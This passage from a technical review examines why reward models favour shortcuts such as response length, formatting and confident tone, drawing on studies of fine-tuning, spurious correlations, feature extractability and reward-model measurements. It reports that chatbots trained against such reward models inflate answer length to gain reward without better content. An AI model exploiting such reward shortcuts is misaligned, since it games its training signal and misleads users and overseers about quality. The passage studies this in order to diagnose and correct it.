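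Linear probing also lost its advantage when the theory's conditions did not hold. With a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning did better on the shifted animal images (71% against 66%). Full fine-tuning also did better when the test images closely resembled the training images. A reward model is more likely to face a large shift, because reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards responses unlike those in the preference data. It is harder to say whether the reward model's pretrained features are good enough, and the answer may differ between correctness and length.

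### Features that the fine-tuning data leave out

A gradient of zero can also preserve a feature that the model would be better without. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LEVI*, give a lemma that they credit to Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*. Take a pretrained linear model with output $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is a cue and $x_2$ the target feature. If $x_1 = 0$ in all the fine-tuning data, then for any loss $\ell$

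$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat{y}}\, x_1 = 0$$

and $w_1$ keeps its pretrained value however long training lasts. When the cue turns up in use, the model still responds to it, although nothing in the fine-tuning data encouraged this. (Weight decay would shrink $w_1$, but only gradually.)

A cue can be present in every response and still give a reward model no training signal if it is equal within each pair, because the score gap cancels whatever the two responses share. A developer who keeps only pairs of equal length therefore removes the correlation between length and preference, but doesn't train the model to drop any weight it already places on length. To train it to drop that weight, the developer can include pairs that differ in length, with the longer response preferred half the time.

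Roh and colleagues limit the lemma to cues that are missing from the fine-tuning data. Length and formatting differ within most preference pairs, so the lemma doesn't explain why reward models favour them. A randomly initialised reward head also has no pretrained weight between a cue and the score.

A reward model can inherit the way the base model represents a cue. In the two-coordinate example, $x_2$ never varied during training, yet its weight rose from 0 to 1.25 because it shared a representation with $x_1$. Similarly, a reward model could learn to favour a confident tone without seeing any pair that differed in tone, if the base model represents confident text and correct text in overlapping directions.

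Roh and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to recommend films and products. Under the distribution shifts they tested, the fine-tuned model did worse than both the pretrained model and a model trained from scratch on the same data. We would expect this if shortcuts from pretraining and fine-tuning add up, but the comparison doesn't identify the features responsible. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) describes a further problem with rare features that pretraining has learned poorly. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to neglect them in favour of well-trained features that matter less to the task.

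### Limiting distortion does not prevent shortcuts

In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) asked whether training the head first also makes a model less reliant on simple features. They paired photographs from CIFAR10, which has ten object classes, with handwritten digits from MNIST, one digit per class. The photograph determined the label, and the digit matched that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

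For the test, they took photographs from another collection, STL10, and paired them with digits either by the same rule or at random. A model that relies on the digits does well in the first case and badly in the second. These are the accuracies with random digits, where chance is about 10%:

| Method | 95% correlation | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
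| Head first, then everything | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Training from scratch | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |

The first three methods started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which already had useful features for recognising objects. Full fine-tuning lost much of that advantage, especially when few or no training images had a digit that conflicted with the label.

Training the head first gave the best result at 95% correlation, apparently because the second stage made the model better at recognising photographs. It doesn't seem to have made the model any less dependent on the digits. The head-first model's accuracy fell 13.7 points, from 97.9% with matching digits to 84.2% with random ones, while linear probing fell 12.5 points, from 91.6% to 79.1%. The head-first model also lost slightly more than the linear probe at the other two correlations.

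Feature distortion arises in directions missing from the training data, whereas a shortcut is present in the data and predicts the label. Linear probing causes no distortion, but it still lost 12 to 18 points because a head fitted to these data gives some weight to the digit.

Training the head first can make a shortcut harder to remove. The gradient $2e\,vx^\top$ depends on both the error $e$ and the head $v$. If the first stage has found a head that fits the data using digits, the error is close to zero, and the parts of the representation that the head ignores receive no gradient. Trivedi and colleagues therefore changed the first stage, for instance by training the head on representations perturbed to make it less certain. This added at least 2 points with random digits, but the best variant gained less than 0.1 points on the animal photographs that Kumar and colleagues also used.

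### Retraining the last layer

A model that follows a shortcut may still represent the target feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a version in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst, was 38.4%. When they replaced the background with plain grey, this rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a model trained on grey backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its output.

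They therefore kept the trained network and replaced only its last layer. The new layer was a linear classifier fitted to held-out examples in which all combinations of label and cue were equally common. They tried this on two image tasks and two text tasks:

| Task | Cue | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type (Waterbirds) | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
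| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The text tasks are closer to reward modelling because they used BERT, an early pretrained language model. They gained only 9 and 15 points in the worst group, compared with 18 and 41 for the image tasks, which suggests that reweighting the final representation solves less of the problem for text.

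Kirichenko and colleagues also used Shah and colleagues' stacked images, in which networks use a digit and ignore the picture below it. Even when a network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, a linear classifier using its representation could accurately identify a second digit or an item of clothing. The classifier failed to recognise cars and trucks when the first digit always predicted the label correctly, but succeeded when the digit did so 99% of the time. A few conflicting examples were therefore enough for the network to learn the harder feature. Preference data contain far more conflicting examples, which make up 35% of the pairs in the example about lead.

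Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, examined where the surviving features come from. A pretrained ResNet-50 with only a new last layer trained on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. Pretraining had supplied most of the necessary features, so Waterbirds is weak evidence that networks learn target features during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved the features more clearly on the other image datasets.

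Izmailov and colleagues then tested group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. It reached 90.6% on Waterbirds, against 68.8% for ordinary training. With new last layers, the two scored 90% and 91.1%, so group DRO had mostly learned a better last layer. The choice of base model had a larger effect on the features. On MultiNLI, pretraining made a large difference, but the choice of pretraining text mattered less. If that also holds for reward models, those built on different base models could share many of their errors.

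Later work has qualified these results. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that a classifier that uses all layers does significantly better on the worst group. This matters for reward models because the standard head uses only the final hidden state. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that common ways of balancing the classes during fine-tuning can reduce worst-group accuracy as training goes on, until it is no better than it would be without balancing.

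More recent papers focus on choosing the training data. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (2025) criticises recent studies for using shortcuts with a much stronger signal than the target feature, which makes the affected examples easy to find. Response length is a weaker cue than the background of a bird photograph, so it may be harder to deal with. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that ordinary training on a well-chosen subset, sometimes only 10% of the data, does better than specialised methods. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that ordinary training learns adequate features. But the subset is difficult to choose because the usual measures of how informative an example is depend largely on the shortcut.

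### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, pretrained small transformers on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter (a, b or c) occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count only b. In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, b occurred exactly once more than a, so a model could get the right answer on those strings by counting a and adding one.

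Whether the model relied on the shortcut depended on its pretraining. When b was the letter to count in only 0.1% of the pretraining examples, the fine-tuned model generally did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When the share was larger, up to 30%, the model learned to count b properly as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. The fine-tuning data were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the pretrained model could already do. This is close to what the inherited-shortcut hypothesis predicts, although the model was very small.

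Fine-tuning changed little inside the models that took the shortcut. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored their ability to count a's and reduced their accuracy on the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small, localised addition a *wrapper* around the old ability. Higher learning rates changed more of the network.

They found something similar in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned one model to avoid plot twists until only 12% of its stories had a twist, the same share as for a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. Then they trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the first model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the second's, so the first model had evidently kept much of its old ability.

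A model can keep information about a feature and still use it badly, so this need not conflict with feature distortion. In the two-coordinate example, no new head could repair the damage because the representation was a single number. A real hidden state has thousands of entries, which leaves much more room for a new head to recover what the old one misses.

### Different faults in a reward model

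None of these experiments used preference pairs or a reward model, but they show that similar errors can have different causes, which need different remedies.

An inherited weight makes the score respond to a cue that never differed within a training pair. Neither gentler fine-tuning nor a new head fitted to the same pairs corrects this, because those pairs contain no information about the cue. The developer needs new pairs in which the cue varies without predicting the label.

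If fine-tuning has damaged the target feature, a probe predicts correctness less accurately from the reward model's hidden states than from the base model's. Training the head first, lowering the learning rate or penalising changes to the hidden states may prevent this damage, but Trivedi and colleagues' results show that none of these measures stops the head from using length.

The remaining possibility is that the head weights the features badly. In that case, a probe can still recover correctness from the reward model's features, but the score follows length when length and correctness conflict. The natural remedy is to fit a new head to balanced pairs, though noisy labels make this harder than it was with the bird images.

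With the 1,000 pairs about lead, a developer might copy Kirichenko and colleagues by keeping all 350 pairs in which the shorter response won and only 350 in which the longer one did. But raters chose longer responses more often only because those were more often correct, so this selection over-represents the pairs in which a shorter response won by mistake. A head that could read correctness perfectly would learn the right weight for correctness, 1.39, but also a weight of $-0.62$ for length. It would then give the shorter of two equally correct responses a 65% chance of winning.

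The developer can avoid this by balancing the pairs by which response is correct instead of which one the raters preferred. The weight on length is then zero, but someone has to check every response for correctness. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) point out more generally in *ShortcutProbe* that existing remedies for shortcuts typically need costly human annotation.

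## Controlled experiments: does decodability before fine-tuning predict use afterwards?

If pretraining affects how easily a model learns each feature, measurements of the base model should predict what the fine-tuned model relies on. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction with text classifiers in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They wanted to explain a puzzling error BERT made after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence entails another. It treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the sentences share all their words. Word overlap was a good cue, but 10% of the training examples with overlap were not entailments. A better feature was available in BERT's hidden states, from which probes could read who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy.

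### Extractability and evidence

Lovering and colleagues proposed that a model's use of the target feature depends on how easy that feature is to extract compared with the cue, and on how many training examples contradict the cue. They tested this with examples that had the target feature, the cue, both or neither. The correct label was positive whenever the target feature was present.

The training data start out half "both" and half "neither", so the cue predicts the label perfectly. The researchers then replace a share $p$ of the data (0, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50%) with cue-only examples, which have a negative label. A classifier that follows the cue gets every cue-only example wrong and the other $1-p$ of the training data right. A classifier's error rate on new cue-only examples therefore measures how much it relies on the cue.

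They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits it takes to encode a feature's labels given the model. The relative extractability of the target feature is

$$\frac{\text{MDL}(\text{cue})}{\text{MDL}(\text{target})}$$

A value above 1 means that the target feature is easier to learn than the cue.

A first experiment used sequences of ten whole numbers and a small recurrent network with no pretraining. The cue was always the presence of the number 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to encode. The four target features, from easiest to hardest, were the presence of the number 1 (0.29 kilobits), a repeated number at the start of the sequence (176 kilobits), two equal neighbours anywhere in the sequence (242 kilobits), and equal first and last numbers (397.64 kilobits).

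With the easiest target, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples were cue-only. With the hardest, it kept relying on the number 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. The exact description lengths of the harder features are not very informative, because for two of the targets the encoding took more than the 200 kilobits needed to send 200,000 yes-or-no labels uncompressed. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the first small blocks of labels.

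### Twenty grammar datasets

The main experiments used English sentences and pretrained models, which had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The target feature was one of three rules:

- A verb agrees with its subject ("the girls are playing").
- Words such as "ever" need a context such as negation ("no girl ever played").
- A verb such as "recognize" can lack an object only in certain constructions ("I know what you recognized").

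The cues included sentence length, tense, whether particular words were present, and whether the nouns were singular. Combinations of rule and cue gave 20 datasets, each with an initial training set of 2,000 examples.

For each dataset and model, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest $p$ at which the model mastered the task, with an F-score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.99. They then compared this amount of evidence with the description lengths. The table gives Spearman correlations across the 20 datasets:

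| Model | Relative extractability of target | MDL of cue alone | MDL of target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GloVe with a recurrent network | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The negative correlations in the first column mean that models needed fewer contradicting examples when the target was relatively easy to extract. Where the target was easier than the cue, the models mostly ignored the cue even at $p = 0$, when the training data gave no reason to prefer either feature. A second measure of extractability, the area under the validation loss curve, gave correlations between −0.56 and −0.81 for the four transformers. The correlation for the GloVe model was 0.02, but that model could learn only 11 of the 20 target features even without a competing cue.

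The description length of the target alone was a poor predictor, especially for RoBERTa and GPT-2. This may be because description length varied much less among targets than among cues. For BERT, it ranged from 93 to 443 bits for targets and from 12 to 3,421 bits for cues. The 20 datasets share three rules and a handful of cues, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent datasets would.

### Length as a cue

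In four of the datasets, grammatical sentences were longer than ungrammatical ones. For BERT, encoding length in these datasets took 28 to 94 bits, while encoding the grammar rule took 183 to 443, or 2 to 16 times as many. If the general pattern holds for length, a model should therefore need many counterexamples to stop using it. But the correlations pool all the cues, so they don't show how closely length followed the pattern.

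Some surface cues were harder to extract. In one dataset, grammatical sentences had only singular nouns, and BERT needed 3,421 bits for that cue but 299 for the rule about missing objects. Researchers therefore have to measure how easily a feature can be extracted from each base model, because a cue that is simple to describe may still be hard to extract.

Lovering and colleagues let every parameter change, so their figures measure how quickly the whole model learns a feature when that feature is the label. Voita and Titov's description lengths instead measure how decodable a feature is from a frozen hidden state. A model could learn a feature quickly in Lovering and colleagues' setup even if no linear probe could find that feature in the base model.

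This measure arguably suits reward models whose developers train all the weights, but it makes the result less surprising because both halves of the comparison involve fine-tuning. If BERT learns length quickly when length is the label, we would expect it to learn it quickly when length merely agrees with the label. The experiments don't show whether a linear probe on a frozen model would also predict reliance. The probe is more relevant for developers who freeze the base and train only a reward head.

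### Differences from preference data

All four transformers mastered the target feature in every dataset at some value of $p$ up to 50%. In the grammar datasets, the label always agreed with the target feature. In the example of 1,000 pairs about lead, rater mistakes weaken the evidence against length. Length fails to predict the label in 350 pairs, but in 150 of those the rater made a mistake, so correctness fails to predict it too. Length and correctness disagree in 250 pairs, and the label agrees with correctness in 200 of them and with length in 50.

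The grammar datasets also can't show whether a model has stopped using the cue. Sentences with the target feature but not the cue were hard to generate, so neither the training data nor the tests contained any. A model that classified a sentence as grammatical only when it both followed the rule and was long would have scored perfectly. In the number task, where such tests were possible, the networks recognised every target when the cue was present but missed some when it was absent. A reward model could similarly learn that length doesn't make a wrong answer good but still score a correct answer higher for being long.

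Lovering and colleagues note that they have not established a causal relationship. The datasets differ in their rule, their cue or both, so the features that were easy to extract may have had something else in common.

### More pretraining can weaken shortcuts

Pretraining can also make a model less likely to follow a cue. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on roughly 30 billion words.

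Each of their 20 tasks paired a linguistic feature with a surface feature. For example, the main verb might end in "-ing" in exactly those training sentences that contained "the". The two features always conflicted in the test sentences, which came from new templates so that a model could not succeed by recognising a familiar pattern. The score was the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature, ranging from 1 for a model that always followed the linguistic feature to −1 for one that always followed the surface feature.

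Warstadt and colleagues first checked that each model could learn each feature by itself. Most could, even after little pretraining. When a surface feature and a linguistic feature both fitted the training data, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. RoBERTa-base often followed the linguistic feature, including in most tasks where the presence of "the" predicted the label perfectly, but it still followed the surface feature much of the time.

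They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with examples in which the features conflicted and the label followed the linguistic one. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic feature when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples conflicted. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. When the choice was between irregular past-tense verbs and capitalised words, RoBERTa-base needed 10 conflicting examples out of 10,000, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

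A model may therefore be able to learn a feature long before it prefers that feature. This is compatible with Lovering and colleagues' results, because the check on single features shows only that a model can learn them, not how many bits they take. Further pretraining may have gradually reduced the number of bits the linguistic features take relative to the surface ones.

These results don't fit the simplest version of the inherited-shortcut hypothesis, in which pretraining makes surface cues easy to detect and fine-tuning exploits them, because the models with the least pretraining had the strongest surface bias. Current base models have trained on far more text than RoBERTa-base, so they may well rely on the form of a verb rather than the presence of "the". But the correctness of a response is much harder to detect than the form of a verb. Warstadt and colleagues note that RoBERTa-base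 still takes surface shortcuts when judging entailment, which requires knowledge of syntax, meaning and the world, and they expect a preference for features that depend on such knowledge to require more data.

Their result for sentence length also differs from what the description lengths in the grammar datasets suggest. Even without conflicting examples, most of the models followed the linguistic feature instead of sentence length, whereas they relied much more on capitalisation than on the linguistic features. The findings on length may differ because each dataset defines length differently, and a small difference in word count is harder to detect than a large one. Two chatbot responses can differ by hundreds of words, so length could be much easier to extract from preference pairs than from single sentences.

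### Reinforcement learning and prompting

Extractability may also matter when developers train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) adapted the design of Lovering and colleagues to GPT-2 in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt had the target feature and in a negative tone otherwise.

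In one task, the target feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the cue was the opening article "A". Prompts beginning "A film review:" had both features, and those beginning "Movie review:" had neither. Prompts beginning "A movie review:" had only the cue, so they supplied the evidence against relying on it.

The relative extractability of the target ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 across six such tasks. When training contained no evidence against the cue, GPT-2 earned more reward on prompts with only one of the two features in tasks where the target was relatively easy to extract. Cruz and colleagues report statistically significant correlations, though from only six tasks. They found the same pattern in four tasks about toxicity, where relative extractability ranged from 0.29 to 3.42, and in a larger version of GPT-2. For the larger model, they used the smaller model's description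 lengths.

The amount of evidence GPT-2 needed also followed extractability. These are the three sentiment tasks in which the cue was easier to extract than the target:

| Target feature | Relative extractability | Share of cue-only prompts for high reward on such prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces near the start | 0.19 | 50% |

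The result in the last row is less successful than it looks. With 50% cue-only prompts, only a quarter of the training prompts required a positive continuation, and the reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Results on prompts with only the target were also mixed. The researchers also excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, which they consider representative of normal practice.

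An existing sentiment classifier supplied the reward in these experiments, and the target feature set its sign. The reward formula did not favour the cue, but the model being trained could still learn to use it. A shortcut in a finished chatbot therefore does not prove that its reward model has one. The experiments also placed the cue in the prompt, whereas length and confident tone are properties of the response.

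A language model can favour one feature over another without further training. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3 with 16 labelled examples chosen so that two features predicted the labels equally well. They then tested it on texts where the two features predicted different labels. On film and restaurant reviews, GPT-3 generally used sentiment rather than length or punctuation.

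On the entailment task, the original GPT-3 followed word overlap in 69.5% of the conflicting cases and length in 52.3%. An instruction-tuned version followed them in 39.2% and 27.3%. The two versions also differed in their pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not explain the whole difference. Developers build reward models on both kinds of base model, so it would be useful to know whether such differences persist after fine-tuning. Si and colleagues did not relate these preferences to extractability, which they say is not straightforward to define when a model learns from its prompt.

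### From decodable to used

Probes can recover even properties that were useless in training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge entailment using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. A probe on one of the models could still tell past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a model of the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary examples.

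Much of this information came from pretraining. The models started from pretrained word vectors, and with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for the same design fell from 82.5% to 61.4% (with the full set of ordinary training examples). These models were recurrent networks and simpler models, not transformers, but the lesson should carry over. If a probe can decode length from a reward model's hidden states, it could probably have decoded length from the base model's too, so its success is weak evidence that the score depends on length.

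Researchers can get better evidence by changing the hidden states and observing the effect on the output. Belinkov reviews several such experiments, whose results conflict. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the directions that the probes used. A property that was easy to probe did not always matter much to the language model's predictions. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted the hidden states using the gradient of a probe for whether the subject and verb were singular or plural. The model then got agreement right more often on examples designed to test agreement, so that probe had found information that the model used.

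These experiments concern what a model uses when it is probed, while Lovering and colleagues try to predict what it will use after further training. Belinkov cites their result as evidence that the more extractable features can also be the ones a model uses. But Tamkin and colleagues, whose study he also reviews, compared probing with fine-tuning on the same task and found that the layers where probes performed well were not always the ones that mattered for fine-tuning. High probe accuracy is thus a weak basis for predicting reliance, and comparing the description lengths of two competing features is a better one.

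Even when a model uses a feature, that feature may not be the cause of a bias in its output. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied retrievers, which score how relevant a document is to a query. Like reward models, retrievers learn by comparison. Their training raises the scores of matching texts relative to others. The researchers trained 25 retrievers, each from a version of BERT with a different random seed.

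Training made gender and occupation easier to extract from the retrievers' representations, as measured by compression (the length of the uncompressed labels divided by their description length). Compression rose by 9 to 47% for gender and by 19 to 38% for occupation, depending on the seed. Gender remained much easier to extract than occupation, so by the reasoning of Lovering and colleagues, the retrievers were at risk of using it as a shortcut. The retrievers also performed differently on questions about women and questions about men.

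To find out whether the gender information caused this gap, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed it with a linear projection. Compression fell to 1.4, where 1 means that the representation doesn't help. Performance dropped by 5 points on questions that specified a gender and stayed the same on neutral questions, so the retrievers had been using the information. But the gap between women and men did not shrink, and the researchers conclude that it came from the questions, the documents or both.

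Orgad and colleagues had found the opposite in classifiers, where removing gender information reduced the bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues repeated that experiment with their own removal method and got equivalent results, so the method doesn't explain the disagreement. The source of a bias apparently varies with the task and the data.

The same ambiguity would affect a reward model that gives longer responses higher scores on average. In the pairs about lead, the longer response is correct 75% of the time, so a model that scored only correctness would also give longer responses higher average scores. Removing length from that model's hidden states would not remove the gap in average scores. Adding empty sentences to a response is a better test, because it doesn't change whether the response is correct.

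### What a direct test would require

None of these experiments trained a reward model on preference pairs. Cruz and colleagues consider it plausible that similar biases arise when training uses human feedback, but their experiments used a sentiment classifier instead. A direct test would measure how easy each cue is to extract from a base model, train a reward model from that base, and then measure how much the reward model relies on each cue.

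The first measurement could use pairs of responses in which the cue is unrelated to quality. For length, the label would be which response is longer. Researchers would repeat this for confident tone, formatting and correctness. They should run each test both with the base model frozen and with all its weights trainable, because only the frozen version measures decodability.

The training data would need pairs in which every cue has the same predictivity, say 65%, and the same relationship to correctness. After training, researchers would measure the model's reliance on each cue and subtract the reliance that the data justify, given how accurately the model can detect correctness. The third link in the hypothesis predicts that the remainder will be larger for cues with shorter description lengths.

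Such a correlation would not prove that extractability was the cause. Lovering and colleagues suggest training a model on an intermediate task to change how extractable a feature is before the final fine-tuning. For a reward model, researchers could train one copy of the base model to recognise confident tone and another to recognise an unrelated property, then fine-tune both copies and the original on the same preference pairs. The second copy would help separate the effect of easier extraction from the effect of extra training. If the reward model from the first copy gave confident tone more weight than the other two did, the most likely explanation would be that confident tone had become easier to extract.

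## Measurements: length, formatting, confident tone and agreement in trained reward models

Researchers have measured what trained reward models favour far more often than they have examined the base models. Testing the inherited-shortcut hypothesis requires evidence on both, and there is little evidence on whether these features can be decoded from base models' representations. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) cites earlier work in which probes recovered a sentence's length from its representation. Lovering and colleagues found that it took fewer than 100 bits to encode length with BERT.

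For the other cues, the closest evidence comes from Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They initialised their reward models from a version of Llama-3.2-1B. For each preference pair, they computed the difference between the original model's hidden states for the two responses. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, on these differences, with at most 32 features in total. On one dataset, some features tracked very brief responses and others tracked full compliance with the request. On another, several tracked formatting. The training objective favoured features related to how well the reward models did on a pair, so these features are not an unbiased list of what the hidden states contain. But the results suggest that length, formatting and compliance can be read from the hidden states before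 reward training begins.

A probe can detect a cue in a model's representations even if the model does not use it. Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT to judge entailment and probed it for word overlap, the cue that misled BERT in the example of the lawyer and the judge. A linear probe detected overlap with 77.4% accuracy in the pretrained model and 88.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. One debiasing method, which gave less weight to examples that a much smaller model already got right, made the model rely less on overlap, raising its accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading overlap from 38.9% to 75.3%. The probe's accuracy also rose, to 93.6%.

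### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama into reward models on three datasets. Human raters labelled WebGPT, which contains long answers to general questions. In the Stack Exchange data, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD used no raters, because a language model wrote one response under a prompt for helpful output and the other under a prompt for unhelpful output.

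| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The correlations are averages over sets of eight responses to the same prompt. Length predicted the labels only weakly, but it strongly predicted the scores. When Singhal and colleagues used these reward models to train chatbots, the average WebGPT answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Answers of a given length scored barely better than before, so the shift to longer answers accounted for 98% of the gain in reward. It accounted for 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack Exchange.

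A high correlation between reward and length doesn't prove that a reward model gives length too much weight. If a model had learned only length, its scores would correlate almost perfectly with length even if it gave length exactly the weight the labels justify. This may be why the correlation was highest on WebGPT, where length predicted the labels least well. The reward model there had learned little else, and its accuracy was only 61.5%.

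The mistakes that the models made with confidence are better evidence of excess weight. Singhal and colleagues followed the score gap on each training pair over several epochs. Most gaps stayed near zero, but when a model strongly favoured the wrong response, that response was usually the longer one. A cue with a predictivity of 56 to 63% justifies an average lead of only 0.2 to 0.5 points, which is too little for a confident prediction. (A very large difference in length may predict the label better than this average suggests.)

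The last column of the table shows the results after the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange the correlation disappeared, so the reward models had learned their length bias from the labels and had no lasting bias of their own. The values became slightly negative, as the weight on length did after balancing the 1,000 pairs about lead. Accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%, barely above chance.

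On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, and length may not be the cause there. Responses written under a prompt for helpful output probably differ from the others in how specific or cooperative they are, and a reward model that favours those properties would also tend to favour longer responses.

Newer reward models behave differently. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and one of those three led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Malik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained the fourth. The OpenAssistant project built the fifth, which is the oldest, on DeBERTa, a variant of BERT.

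The test used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem, Fein and colleagues had a language model produce a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct one with about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Change (points) |
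|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen Institute (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually picked the correct one when it was much longer. The other four models lost accuracy when the correct solution was padded. A 477-word solution to a school problem is arguably worse than a 171-word one, and the rewriting may have introduced some errors. Part of the penalty could therefore be justified, but a correct solution should still score higher than an incorrect one.

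The penalty doesn't extend to every kind of response. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the Skywork model built on Llama tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. These figures pool all the prompts, so they partly reflect which prompts call for long answers. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, the absolute correlation averaged only 0.10 across the five models. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with a similar measure, but they used different prompts and responses from different chatbots.

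### Formatting

Bold text and lists are marked by characters such as asterisks and line breaks, which a language model processes directly as tokens. In most preference datasets, they are slightly more common in the preferred response. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted several such patterns in four datasets. In almost 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, 38.8% of preferred responses contained a list, against 31.7% of the others. For bold text, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. In data from the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, 42.8% of preferred responses contained bold text, against 16.8% of the others, a much larger gap.

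To measure reliance, Zhang and colleagues collected 200 responses with each pattern, removed the pattern and left the rest of the response as it was. They then checked which version each model preferred. For FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B, they also had the counts from its training data:

| Pattern | In preferred training responses | In rejected training responses | Reward model prefers version with pattern |
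|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
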